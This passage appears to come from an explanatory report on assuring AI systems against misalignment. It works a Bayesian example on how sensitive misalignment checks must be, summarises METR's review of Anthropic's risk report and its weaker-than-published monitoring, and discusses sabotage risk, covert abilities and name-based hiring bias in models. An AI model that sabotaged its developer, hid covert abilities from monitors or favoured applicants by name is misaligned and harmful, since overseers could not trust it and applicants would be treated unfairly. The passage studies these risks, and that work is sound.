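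Much of the rest depends on that claim, because finding no serious misalignment is reassuring only if the checks would have found it. Suppose someone initially puts the chance of serious misalignment at 10%, and the checks then find none. If the checks detect serious misalignment 90% of the time, the chance falls to 0.01 / 0.91, or 1.1%. If they detect it only 30% of the time, the chance falls to 0.07 / 0.97, or 7.2%.

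Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

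Jurkovic and colleagues gave an outside opinion on a written argument and did not audit the models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

An assurance claim can legitimately rest on a model's limited ability, but it holds only while that ability stays limited. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered the older models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, had already relied partly on limited ability. Anthropic acknowledges that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that covert abilities may already be stronger than it believes. Each more capable model therefore needs new evidence, even if the safeguards stay the same.

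A model may be too weak to sabotage a company without being noticed, because that takes considerable skill. An employer cannot use the same argument to rule out bias in a hiring model, because favouring one name over another takes no skill. Karvonen and Marks found this bias in every model they tested.
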